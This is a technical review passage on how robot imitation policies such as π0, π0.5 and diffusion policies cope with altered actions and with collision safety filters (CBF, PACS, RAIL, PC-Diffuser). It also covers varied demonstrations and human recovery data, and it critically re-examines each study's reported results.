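*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well VLAs continue from unfamiliar states when nothing alters their actions. It changed the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5. If these are radians, the usual unit, that is about 6 to 29 degrees.

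π0's success fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 37.2%, and UniVLA, which did best in this test, from 95.2% to 50.3%. Only OpenVLA did worse than π0, at 4.1%.

π0 had been the most robust model in Guo and colleagues' comparison. Coping with noise is therefore poor evidence that a policy can continue from a pose it has never seen. Small random errors that mostly cancel may keep the arm so close to familiar poses that they hardly test this ability. The changed starting poses, however, may be further from the demonstrations than a safety filter's typical correction would take the robot.

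More varied training data only modestly improved how well the policy handled changed starting poses. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions. Success with changed camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. This may be because the correct movement stays the same when the camera moves but changes when the arm starts in a different pose.

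### Training on the worst small error

Guo and colleagues tried to make π0 more robust to altered actions without new demonstrations. Ordinary flow matching trains the network to output the direction A − z from a blend of random noise z and a demonstrated chunk A. Their method adds a second version of each example:

1. The program searches for an error δ, with no component larger than 0.03, that makes the flow-matching loss as large as possible when A + δ replaces A. The search takes three steps of 0.01, each in the direction that increases the loss.
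2. The network then trains on the sum of the two losses,

‖v − (A − z)‖² + ‖v′ − (A + δ − z)‖²,

where v is its output for the original blend and v′ its output for the blend that contains A + δ.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let r be the network's error in one component, and ignore the difference between v and v′. The worst δ then has a size of 0.03 and the sign that makes the error larger, so this component contributes

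(|r| + 0.03)² = r² + 0.06·|r| + 0.0009

to the second loss. The network pays for the same errors as in ordinary training, with an additional penalty proportional to their size. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' own interpretation that the method penalises examples the network fits badly. They also compare it to label smoothing, a technique that makes a network less certain of its training answers.

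Both losses use the same camera images, so this part of the method adds no new states. It pairs a familiar state with a slightly wrong action, whereas Pomerleau's shifted images and DART's noisy demonstrations pair displaced states with the actions that correct them.

The full method also trains on altered images and instructions, with the demonstrated action unchanged. The table gives success rates in percent for π0, for each part of the training alone, and for both together.

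| Disturbance | π0 | Altered inputs only | Altered actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.9 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Uniform noise | 63.5 | 66.8 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.4 | 31.9 | 36.3 | 36.0 |
| Constant offset | 23.0 | 37.0 | 44.9 | 42.3 |
| Extreme values | 52.7 | 54.0 | 56.9 | 58.7 |
| Sudden spikes | 51.7 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| External push | 37.1 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 |

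Across the five altered actions, average success rose from 44.5% to 53.3%, with almost no loss in undisturbed episodes. Allowing errors of up to 0.06 in training gave nearly the same average, 53.2%. At an action noise of 0.1, where π0 had failed completely, the gain was 8.7 percentage points.

The external push is the more direct test of recovery, because it displaces the robot and was not part of the training. Success rose by only 3.7 points with the full method and by 1.9 points with altered actions alone. This suggests the policy learned little about how to recover from new states.

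With a constant offset, by contrast, training on altered actions nearly doubled success. The offset keeps displacing the robot, so a policy has to keep correcting for it. But training on altered inputs alone also raised success, from 23.0% to 37.0%, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on practising with wrong actions.

The gains were larger on a real Fairino FR5 arm. Guo and colleagues trained on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, then disturbed the motor calibration and the communication with the arm, as well as the images, lighting and instructions. Across all disturbances, their method succeeded 65.6 percentage points more often than the best alternative. On one task, π0's success rate rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while the new method reached 92.5% with 25 and 95.0% with 100. These results combine all the disturbances, so they don't show how much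 the training on altered actions contributed.

Guo and colleagues observed that π0 often could not recover after a single wrong action, which they blame on the lack of recoveries in its training data. Their method does not add any recoveries, and they credit its success to smoother and more stable actions, which would reduce the need for recovery without teaching it. Running their policy from Fei and colleagues' changed starting poses would help show whether it has also learned to recover, since smoother actions alone should do little for a robot that starts in an unfamiliar state.

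## A collision filter on a diffusion policy working beside people

Unlike noise and delay, a collision filter alters actions mainly when something comes close to the robot. Römer and colleagues tested two such filters on diffusion policies. The control barrier function (CBF) program executes the permitted action closest to the policy's, which may push the arm off its path. The other filter, which they call path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), keeps the arm on its path and only slows or stops it. A robot sorting blocks beside a person completed 43% of the trials with the CBF and 80% with PACS. Römer and colleagues attribute the difference to out-of-distribution states, but some of it may have other causes.

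### Braking along the intended path

PACS treats an action chunk as a path through space and decides how fast the robot may move along it. On the real arm it works as follows:

1. The policy outputs 16 changes in joint angles. The robot uses the first six, each meant to last 33 milliseconds.
2. A program adds these changes up, starting from the arm's current position, to get a series of waypoints.
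3. A planner computes the fastest movement through the waypoints that respects the limits on joint speed, acceleration and jerk. The result is a timed trajectory.
4. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter takes the next short step of this trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre that stops the arm further along the same path. It computes the space the arm could occupy during this movement and the space the person could reach in the same time.
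5. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.
6. When the time for the six actions is up, the policy takes a new observation and plans from wherever the arm is.

The arm starts at rest and takes a step only if it can follow that step with a stop already checked to be safe, so it always has a safe stop available. This method comes from earlier work by Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). To compute the space a person could reach, they assume, for example, that each body part can move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, and they allow for measurement errors and sensor delay.

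A joint turning at 1.25 radians per second needs about 0.15 seconds to stop within the acceleration and jerk limits that Römer and colleagues set for the trajectory. A hand can travel 24 cm in that time, so the arm has to start braking while the hand is still 24 cm from the space the arm would sweep, even if the person is reaching for something else.

In the sorting task, the filter enforces the rule against touching a person while the robot is moving. Two other tasks are taking a block from a person's hand and putting a fork into the mouth of a model face. In these, the filter limits the energy of a possible impact to 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for the face, where the eye sets the limit. If the robot's moving part had a mass of 2 kg, these limits would correspond to speeds of about 51, 12 and 3 cm per second.

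Earlier path-consistent filters for learned policies accepted one goal position at a time, on the assumption that the robot would stop there. Given a chunk of actions, a robot using such a filter would have to stop at every waypoint or skip some. The planner in step 3 removes this problem.

### Why the policy does not observe its speed

Braking keeps the arm in positions like those in the demonstrations, but if a policy also observes joint speeds, a stopped arm could still be unlike its training data. The demonstrators moved steadily towards a block, so their recordings would rarely show an arm at rest partway there. Römer and colleagues therefore gave the real robot's policies only camera images and joint angles. A stopped arm then produces nearly the same observation as one moving through the same position, and the policy continues the movement as soon as the filter allows.

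The policy in their simulations did not follow this rule completely. It received the positions of the gripper and the objects at the last two time steps, so it could infer their speed. Braking still caused no measurable loss there, so leaving out the speed may matter less than argued. It could matter more for policies with memories as long as those Zeng and colleagues tested, because a stop of a second or two would fill their whole input with nearly identical frames.

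### Three simulated tasks with a moving sphere

For the simulations, Römer and colleagues modified three Robomimic tasks by adding a sphere that moves across the tabletop in preset patterns. The policy had learned each task from 200 human demonstrations. The table gives the success rates in percent, from 100 runs per task.

| Controller and filter | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
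| Original controller, no filter | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| Joint-space controller, filter off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| CBF | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Braking with single actions, no contact while moving | 97 | 26 | 0 | 41 |
| Braking with single actions, gentle contact allowed | 94 | 33 | 4 | 44 |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

All the filters work with the joint-space controller, so the fair baseline for them is 70%. PACS is within two points of that, a difference that chance could produce in 300 runs.

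The fall from 91% to 70% came from switching controllers, not from the safety filters. The policy outputs changes in the gripper's pose, which the original controller follows directly. The controller used with the filters takes joint angles, so a program first converts the pose changes. Römer and colleagues think small inaccuracies in this conversion caused most of the loss on Square. If so, the conversion also altered the actions, and did more harm than the braking. However, the two controllers also ran with different settings. The original executed eight 50-millisecond actions before each new observation, and the other executed two 100-millisecond actions.

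Römer and colleagues report their gains as percentages, but the figures are percentage points. The "68%" improvement over the CBF is the difference between 72% and 4%, so PACS succeeded about 18 times as often. The "28%" gain from planning a trajectory through the whole chunk is the difference between 69% and 41%, or between 72% and 44%. On the real sorting task, the "37%" gain is the difference between 80% and 43%, a relative increase of 86%. Their overall gain of 51% matches the average of a 65-point gap in simulation and the 37-point gap on the real robot.

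### Sorting blocks beside a person

The real-world experiments used a Franka arm and policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task. In the sorting task, the robot puts two red blocks into a box while a person, moving in different ways and at different speeds, takes three green ones from the same table. The table gives, in percent, success rates from 30 trials and the share of time steps in which the robot broke the safety rule when the filter was off.

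| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success with PACS | Unsafe time, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100 | 97 | 32 |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77 | 80 | 41 |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63 | 63 | 85 |

With PACS the robot never broke the rule, and no success rate changed by more than one trial in 30. These results agree with Wen and colleagues' finding that a robot loses little by waiting if it then acts on a fresh observation.

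Römer and colleagues tested the CBF only on the sorting task, because they consider it less suitable for tasks that involve contact. It succeeded in 13 trials, compared with 24 for PACS and 23 without a filter. With so few trials, the true gap between the two filters is uncertain, but it is probably between about 14 and 59 percentage points. Successful trials took an average of 35.8 seconds with the CBF (standard deviation 18.8) and 32.6 seconds with PACS (standard deviation 11.1).

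### Do unfamiliar states explain the gap?

The main evidence for the explanation is a plot of the gripper's paths in randomly selected sorting trials, drawn over the region the demonstrations cover. The CBF pushes the gripper out of this region, and some of the trials fail there. With PACS, the gripper slows down near the person but stays inside the region. Römer and colleagues add that a policy usually needed a few seconds to recover from a push, if it recovered at all.

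The plot shows only where the gripper was, but the policy acts on camera images and joint angles. These may be unfamiliar even when the gripper is inside the region, or manageable when it is outside. The study includes no count of how many failures came after the gripper left the region, and no separate measure of how unfamiliar the states were.

Such a measure existed. A month earlier, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, had scored observations with two small neural networks. The first network, g, keeps its random initial weights. The second, f, learns to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. For an observation o, the score is

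s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖.

The score is low for observations like those in the successful runs and tends to be high for others, where f never learned to match g. If the explanation is right, the score should rise after the CBF's pushes and stay high before the failures. A high score alone would not prove the explanation, because policies can handle some unfamiliar observations. The method therefore predicts a failure only if the score stays high and the policy's sampled actions are also unusually scattered.

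The way the robot executes a chunk could also have contributed to the gap in simulation. Braking with single actions never leaves the path, yet it scored 28 points below PACS. If the CBF also ran without PACS's trajectory planner, its score may have dropped for the same reason. On Square, single-action braking succeeded in 0% to 4% of runs and the policy without a filter in only 34%, so the CBF's 0% is weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliar states. Lift is more informative, because single-action braking succeeded in at least 94% of runs and the CBF in 11%. On the real arm, execution is an unlikely cause, because with nobody in the workspace the robot sorted the blocks in 93% of trials whether it used PACS's planner or sent the policy's actions straight to the motors.

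The two filters also enforce different rules. The CBF keeps a positive distance between the arm and the obstacle, whereas PACS allows a hand to touch an arm that has stopped. If a person reaches 10 cm further towards a waiting arm, the CBF can force the arm to retreat, while PACS leaves it where it is. Under the CBF, the sphere in the simulation could therefore have kept forcing the arm away from its target, and even a policy that could return would have lost time on every pass.

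Singletary, Guffey and colleagues developed the CBF used in these tests for a robot that fries food (*Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation*, 2022). Their filter adjusts trajectories that a planner computed in advance, so the original trajectory is still available as a reference after the filter pushes the arm aside. A policy that outputs displacements has no such reference and plans again from the arm's new position.

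Their filter can also be very cautious. To cover errors in the computed gradient of the distance h, one version of the condition adds a margin to the standard inequality:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h + 2·J·q,

where J is the most that a turn of the joints can move a point on the arm and q is the maximum joint speed. With J = 0.8 metres per radian, q = 1 radian per second and α = 5 per second, the right-hand side is positive whenever the arm is within 32 cm of the obstacle. The arm then has to back away, even from an obstacle that is standing still. Römer and colleagues do not report their α or whether they used this margin. A filter this cautious could prevent many grasps, however good the policy was.

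The filter could also have stalled the robot at an unwanted resting point. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) proves that this can happen even in simple systems when a quadratic program combines a CBF with a goal-seeking term. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* adds that a filtered robot can move away without limit, even though its controller would be stable without the filter. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, suspected that CBF-filtered policies fail partly because nothing guides them around the obstacle and back, but adding a route raised safe success only from 47.2% to 49.7%.

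Unfamiliar states remain the most likely main cause of failure on the real sorting task, where the plotted paths support this explanation and the execution method made no difference to success. The 4% result in simulation is harder to interpret. It would help to test the same CBF with a conventional controller that can reach the goal from any position. If that robot also failed, the cause would be the filter or its settings.

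### When the obstacle does not move away

Braking cannot get a robot past an obstacle that stays on its path. The arm stops in front of the obstacle and, if the policy keeps proposing the same path, stays there until time runs out. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and left static ones to future work. In the first version of their paper, they explain that planning around an obstacle would require a policy that takes a description of the constraint as input. Huang and colleagues cite this limit of braking as a reason to let the filter move the robot off the path and to train the policy for what happens afterward.

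A generative policy can also produce a different path when it samples again. *RAIL* (Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning), an earlier filter by Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), benefits from this. It computes the volume the arm would sweep during its next actions. It accepts those actions only if the volume touches no obstacle and a separate planner can find a safe stopping movement from their end point. Otherwise the robot follows the last stopping movement that passed the check, while the policy keeps proposing new chunks. In one simulated run, the policy repeatedly proposed unsafe movements through a narrow gap until it produced a safe one that RAIL accepted.

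RAIL assumes that the obstacles stand still and that their positions are known. Its stopping movements can depart from the policy's path, although the planner can try to stay close to it. The table gives results in percent for point robots in two mazes and for an arm that moves a can to a bin in a cluttered scene. ACT is another policy that predicts action chunks.

| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Success with RAIL | Safe success, no filter | Safe success with RAIL |
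|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 100 | 97 | 15 | 97 |
| Large maze, diffusion policy | 100 | 95 | 15 | 95 |
| Can, diffusion policy | 78 | 68 | 58 | 68 |
| Can, ACT | 74 | 58 | 62 | 58 |

The maze results show that a filter can stop a robot often and still let it finish. Without a learned policy to guide it over long distances, RAIL's planner reached the goal in only 58% and 49% of episodes. But the improvement in safe success looks larger than it would with an ordinary policy, because Jung and colleagues deliberately used training data that contained wall collisions.

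With the can, RAIL lowered the overall success rate by 10 points for the diffusion policy and 16 for ACT. Römer and colleagues cite a notable drop in task performance as evidence that such filters distort the policy's actions. But part of the drop occurred because the unfiltered policies often succeeded by pushing the clutter aside, which RAIL forbids. The unfiltered diffusion policy completed the task but broke a safety rule in 20% of its episodes. With RAIL, its safe success rate rose by 10 points, though its episodes took nearly twice as long, at 1,385 steps instead of 723. For ACT, only 12% of episodes were unsafe successes, and the filter also reduced its safe successes.

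The effect of RAIL also depended on how many actions the policy executed from each chunk. Jung and colleagues trained eight versions of each policy with different settings and measured how RAIL changed their safe success. Diffusion policies gained 9.25 points on average when they executed eight actions at a time and 2.25 points with 16. ACT gained 2 points with eight actions and lost 7.2 with 16. RAIL accepts or rejects all these actions together, so one unsafe action near the end of a long sequence stops the robot. Individual results varied widely, with one version of ACT losing 18 points and one diffusion policy gaining 16.

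Jung and colleagues also ran RAIL on a real arm that carried a bottle past wine glasses and stacked blocks. RAIL's filter took 0.42 seconds per plan, whereas one safety check in PACS takes 0.2 milliseconds. PACS can therefore react to a moving hand, while RAIL would be too slow.

### Braking in traffic

The results so far might suggest that CBFs are unsuitable for imitation policies. However, a CBF can also keep a robot on its path if the program may change only the speed. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, applied this to a diffusion model that plans a car's route. A tracking controller works out the steering that follows the planned route, and the filter keeps this steering fixed. It then finds the speed v closest to the planned speed for which

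c·v ≥ −α·h,

where h is the distance to another vehicle minus a safety margin, and c·v is how fast the car's own movement changes h.

For the gripper in the earlier example that approached an obstacle at an angle, c is −0.8, because it closes on the obstacle at four fifths of its speed. At 10 cm from the obstacle with α = 1 per second, the highest permitted speed is 10/0.8 = 12.5 cm per second, half of what the policy proposed. Slowing to this speed is the braking solution that the ordinary CBF program did not select.

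As long as h is not negative, standing still satisfies the condition, so the program has a solution. Collisions are still possible, because c·v covers only the car's own movement, and another vehicle can drive into a car that has stopped.

Ku and Lyu tested PC-Diffuser on 68 simulated traffic scenarios, chosen because the original planner collided in all of them. PC-Diffuser collided in seven (10.29%). MPC-CBF, a planner with CBF constraints that was free to change the steering, collided in 79.29%. In one left turn across oncoming traffic, MPC-CBF swerved into the oncoming lane, while PC-Diffuser waited and then turned. The percentages for the competing methods fit a set of 70 scenarios better than one of 68, so the sets may have differed slightly, but two scenarios cannot account for a 69-point gap.

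The scenarios were selected because the original planner failed in them, which makes the fall from 100% look larger than it would in ordinary traffic. They made up about 7% of the Val14 benchmark. On the whole benchmark, a driving score from 0 to 1 that combines safety, progress and comfort rose from 0.83 to 0.88. On a second set of difficult scenarios, it rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The filter therefore improved safety without making driving worse overall.

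It is uncertain how much of this comes from staying on the path, because PC-Diffuser also applies the filter at every denoising step, measures the distance between vehicles differently and considers only vehicles that come close. Ku and Lyu removed several components one at a time, but never path consistency. When they applied the filter only once, to the finished plan, the collision rate was 16.91%, so filtering during denoising explains little of the gap to MPC-CBF. Replacing the controller that makes the plan physically drivable raised the rate to 21.32%.

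Ku and Lyu object to the fallback in PACS and RAIL because emergency braking can itself be dangerous in dense traffic. Their filter also slows the car to avoid collisions, but it adjusts the speed over the whole planned route, so the car can begin to yield earlier. Filtering at every denoising step takes so much computing time that the planner can make only two plans a second.

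## An obstacle on the path, with narrow and with varied demonstrations

Huang and colleagues let a safety filter push the robot's arm aside when an obstacle blocks its path, because braking alone would not get it past. They also changed the demonstrations so that the policy could continue from wherever the filter left the arm. They call the combination InteR-VLA, for "intervention robustness". All the filtered policies use the same filter, so differences between them come from the training data.

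A Franka arm performed two tabletop tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and pushing an open teacup drawer shut. In every test episode, an obstacle stood on the shortest path to the goal. The filter, which reuses the design of an earlier system, VLSA, locates the obstacle with a depth camera and approximates it as an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and the filter's CBF measures the separation between the two.

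The two policies were π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. For each task, training used a base set of 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 further ones of a single kind:

- **Ordinary:** The demonstrator takes the direct path. Obstacles are present but not in the way.
- **Varied paths:** There is no obstacle on the path, but the demonstrator reaches the goal along curved routes or routes shifted to the left or right.
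- **Avoiding paths:** An obstacle blocks the direct path, and the demonstrator goes over it or around it on either side.

The policies trained on ordinary demonstrations ran both with and without the filter, and the other two kinds ran only with it. The table gives success rates in percent for these four conditions, with each rate measured over 20 episodes.

| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied paths, filter | Avoiding paths, filter |
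|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

Without the filter, the robot hit the obstacle in every episode, so its safe success rate was zero. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle, so all its successes were safe.

### An exception to the rule

When π0.5 was trained on ordinary demonstrations, the filter cut its successes across both tasks from 15 in 40 episodes to 2. GR00T N1.5's successes fell only from 21 to 16, which could be due to chance, and on the sponge task it succeeded in one more episode with the filter than without it.

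A filter therefore does not always lower the success of a policy trained on narrow data. Huang and colleagues write that filtering sacrifices success because the corrections lead to states that the training data covers poorly, but this describes only three of their four comparisons, and they do not explain the exception. GR00T's earlier training may have taught it better movements for unfamiliar positions. The baseline may also be too low, because the unfiltered robot hit the obstacle every time, and those collisions could have caused about as many failures as the filter did. A baseline measured with a clear path would better show how much the filter lowers success, but the study does not include one.

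Under the same filter, both models did better in all four rows when trained on varied paths or avoiding paths than when trained on ordinary demonstrations. For GR00T, varied paths raised successes from 16 to 29 out of 40 episodes, which is unlikely to be chance. Ordinary training data limited GR00T too, even on the task where adding the filter did not reduce its successes.

Training on demonstrations that avoided the obstacle led to 66 successes in 80 episodes, and training on varied paths led to 57, a difference that could be due to chance. Varied demonstrations are easier to prepare because nobody has to know in advance what the obstacle will be.

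### Unfamiliar states, stalls or fewer corrections

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to out-of-distribution states, which they illustrate with a schematic. They do not measure how unfamiliar the states were after a correction, and two other explanations also fit the results.

The arm may have stalled, as a filtered robot can when it heads straight at an obstacle, because the obstacle in this experiment stood directly in the way. A policy that has learned curved paths would propose some sideways movement and could slip past. The partial scores fit an early stall. They track four milestones in the sponge task: approaching the sponge, grasping it, moving it to the basket and placing it inside. With ordinary demonstrations and the filter, π0.5 averaged 0.13 out of 1. If the milestones count equally, it missed the first one in at least 13 of the 20 episodes. However, an arm that wandered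 off after a correction would have scored just as badly.

The filter may also have had less to correct. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of episodes after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on avoiding paths, compared with none after ordinary training. With the filter, the policy trained on varied paths succeeded in 65% of episodes, and the arm might have missed the obstacle in all of those anyway. The policy trained on avoiding paths succeeded in 75%, more than the 65% that were collision-free without the filter, so the filter probably prevented a collision in a few of those successes.

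Tests with unfamiliar obstacles give better evidence that the policies could cope with corrections. Without the filter, the same two π0.5 policies avoided collisions in only 50% and 35% of these episodes, so the filter had more collisions to prevent. Huang and colleagues varied the size, type and location of the obstacles, for example doubling their width. With the filter on, policies trained on either kind of varied data outperformed those trained on ordinary data by at least 20 percentage points in every setting. They also tried two obstacles in the sponge task and a gooseneck-shaped object in the drawer task. π0.5 succeeded in at least 55% of these episodes with either kind of varied data, and in 0% and 5% with ordinary data.

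Counting the corrections in each episode and measuring how long the arm stood still would help to separate the three explanations. The unfiltered runs do show that varied demonstrations cannot replace the filter. Even with familiar obstacles, the better of the two policies collided in one episode out of five.

### The argument from coverage

Huang and colleagues support their choice of data with a short proof. Let p₀(s) be the density of state s in the ordinary demonstrations, p_V(s) its density in the varied ones, and p_F(s) its density when the policy runs with the filter. They measure the gap between two distributions q and r by the total variation distance,

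TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds.

This is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap (many textbooks halve it). If a share β of the demonstrations is varied, the training states follow the mixture

p = (1 − β)·p₀ + β·p_V.

The claim is that if the varied demonstrations are closer to the filtered states than the ordinary ones are, then so is any mixture that contains some of them. The proof has three steps:

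1. Subtracting p_F from the mixture gives p − p_F = (1 − β)(p₀ − p_F) + β(p_V − p_F).
2. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Integrating over all states therefore gives TV(p, p_F) ≤ (1 − β)·TV(p₀, p_F) + β·TV(p_V, p_F).
3. By assumption, TV(p_V, p_F) is smaller than TV(p₀, p_F), so for any β above zero the right-hand side is smaller than TV(p₀, p_F).

In the experiment, β is 150/200 = 0.75. If the distance from the filtered states were 1.8 for the ordinary demonstrations and 1.2 for the varied ones, it would be at most 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.35 for the mixture.

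The proof assumes its most important claim, that the states on curved and shifted paths resemble those a filter produces. This is plausible for a filter that pushes the arm sideways, but the study does not measure it. The proof also treats p_F as fixed, although a policy trained on different data proposes different actions and so reaches different states under the filter.

Closer coverage does not guarantee that the robot completes its task. If the policy's error at each state is measured from 0 to 1, its average over the filtered states can exceed its average over the training states by up to half the total variation distance between the two state distributions. At a distance of 1.35, a policy with an average error of 1% in training could have an average error of 68.5% under the filter. Even a small average error can make the robot fail the task if errors compound during an episode.

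Total variation also measures how much two state distributions overlap and ignores how far apart they are. If two demonstrated paths share no states with the filtered path, both have the maximum total variation of 2 from it, even if one is 1 mm away and the other half a metre. A network can probably generalise across 1 mm but not across half a metre. Measuring error by whether continuous actions match exactly has the same weakness.

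The bound keeps falling as β rises, so minimising it would mean replacing all the ordinary demonstrations with varied ones. It has no term for how hard the varied demonstrations are to learn from.

### Separating variety from quantity

More data usually improves a policy, but Huang and colleagues gave every policy 200 demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations cannot explain the differences. The amount of data is still not perfectly matched, because a curved path probably takes longer than a straight one and so contains more recorded steps.

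Varied data still helped when 50 demonstrations were added instead of 150. The two kinds brought π0.5 to 60% and 50% on the sponge task, while 200 ordinary demonstrations, twice as many in total, brought it to 5%.

Another test varied the number of routes past the obstacle in the demonstrations and kept the amount of data constant. Success on the sponge task was higher with two routes (left and right) than with one (above), and higher still with all three. The first increase may not be due to the number of routes, because the two-route data left out the route above, and going over an obstacle may be harder than going around it.

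The benefit also carried over between tasks. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task. The policy then closed the drawer in 65% of filtered episodes, compared with 5% after ordinary training, although nobody had demonstrated a detour to the drawer. Demonstrators might therefore not have to vary their paths for every task a VLA learns.

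### When variety hurts

Demonstrations can also vary too much. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a program generate demonstrations that approach the target through a point on a circle above it. A wider circle made the approaches more varied. As the approaches became more varied, the success rate of diffusion policies trained from scratch often rose and then fell. The success rate of π0.5, fine-tuned to stack cubes, fell more or less steadily from the start.

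Luo and colleagues argue that varied paths fill gaps in the data but also make the right action ambiguous, because the same picture can precede several different routes. A policy that already performs well has few gaps left to fill, so the ambiguity outweighs the benefit. They suggest using a policy's success after training on narrow data to judge whether varied data will help. By that standard, π0.5 had much to gain in the filter experiment, where ordinary training led to 5% success. The cube-stacking tests had no filter or obstacle to push the arm off its path. The two results are compatible, but together they suggest that demonstrations collected to prepare a policy for the filter could lower its success when the path is clear.

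Variety can also help π0.5 without a filter. In *DiscoDemo*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generator to find several ways of completing a task, rewarding differences only between successful attempts. To compare it with other methods of generating data, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,000 demonstrations from each. With the generator's data, average success over four tasks was 78% on a real robot, compared with 39% for the best alternative. In simulation, it was 62% compared with 40%. The low scores of the alternatives suggest that there were still gaps to fill, which fits Luo and colleagues' explanation.

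The kind of variation in the demonstrations also matters. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that differences between demonstrators can hinder imitation learning, and that removing the differences in their speed significantly improved performance. Someone recording detours for a filtered robot might therefore do best to vary the route but keep a steady pace.

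### Corrections and recoveries from people

Varied demonstrations prepare a policy for places where it might end up. A more direct method, which goes back to DAgger, is to collect data where the robot has gone wrong. Ordinary recordings contain little such data. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes.

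In their own method, a person watches the policy run and takes over when it is about to fail. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar state, then completes the current step of the task, and the episode ends. Moving back undoes some progress, but it usually takes less precision than finishing the step from an awkward position, so the policy should learn it from fewer examples. Once it can move back, the policy can attempt the step several times. HG-DAgger-style corrections, by contrast, mostly continue the task from the unfamiliar state.

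With five hours of data, the resulting policy hung a shirt on a hanger and put it on a rack in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75% on a very similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. The robots and networks differed, so the data may not account for the whole gain. In a comparison Hu and colleagues ran on their own robot, the method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations and did better than HG-DAgger.

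In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested recovery separately by starting the robot in failed states. Their four tasks included sweeping a table and stacking cubes. People also demonstrated successes and recoveries with their own hands while a camera recorded their view. This produced about ten times as many recoveries per hour as steering the robot. The table gives average success rates in percent, each from 80 trials.

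| Training data | Normal start | Failed start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus 300 human successes | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 56.3 | 52.5 |
| The same, plus 300 human recoveries | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| The same data, with the EgoRecovery method | 80.0 | 85.0 |

Human recordings cannot show which motor commands the robot should use. EgoRecovery takes only the size and timing of the correction from them, and a separate network output determines when a correction is necessary. With 300 human recoveries and no robot recoveries, the success rate on failed starts rose to just 8.8%.

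Training on ordinary successes did not help from the failed starts, much as 200 ordinary demonstrations barely helped π0.5 under the filter. But the policy with robot recoveries had twice as many robot demonstrations as the first policy, and Ge and colleagues did not test a policy trained on 100 robot successes. The failed starts also involved the same kinds of failure as the recoveries in training, so the 85% does not apply to new kinds.

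In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with equal amounts of additional demonstration data. They trained π0.5 on 200 demonstrations, then added 50 or 100 episodes of either corrections or more demonstrations. Corrections worked better at both amounts on all four tasks in which a person could take over. On the hardest of the four, passing a marker from one robot hand to the other, success rose from 10% to 65% after 50 corrections and to 70% after 100.

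Returning to an earlier state also helps after altered actions. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 from 200 states in which a Libero task had gone off course. In 127 of these, strong random noise added to a policy's actions during the first 150 steps had caused the problem. π0.5 succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 94.2% from normal starts. Part of this gap exists because the benchmark excludes states that were nearly always easy for a group of reference policies. Restarting 30 steps earlier raised success to 74.0%, and handing control for 30 steps to a network trained on other policies' recoveries raised it to 71.2%. A simulator can restart from an earlier point by replaying the episode, but a real robot would have to put displaced objects back.

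If the obstacle stays in place, moving back returns the arm to a state from which the policy may propose the same blocked path, and the filter would push the arm away again. Varied paths, or paths that avoid the obstacle, give the policy another route to try. Corrections could do the same if people collected them with the obstacle in place and the filter running, but none of these studies of corrections used a safety filter.

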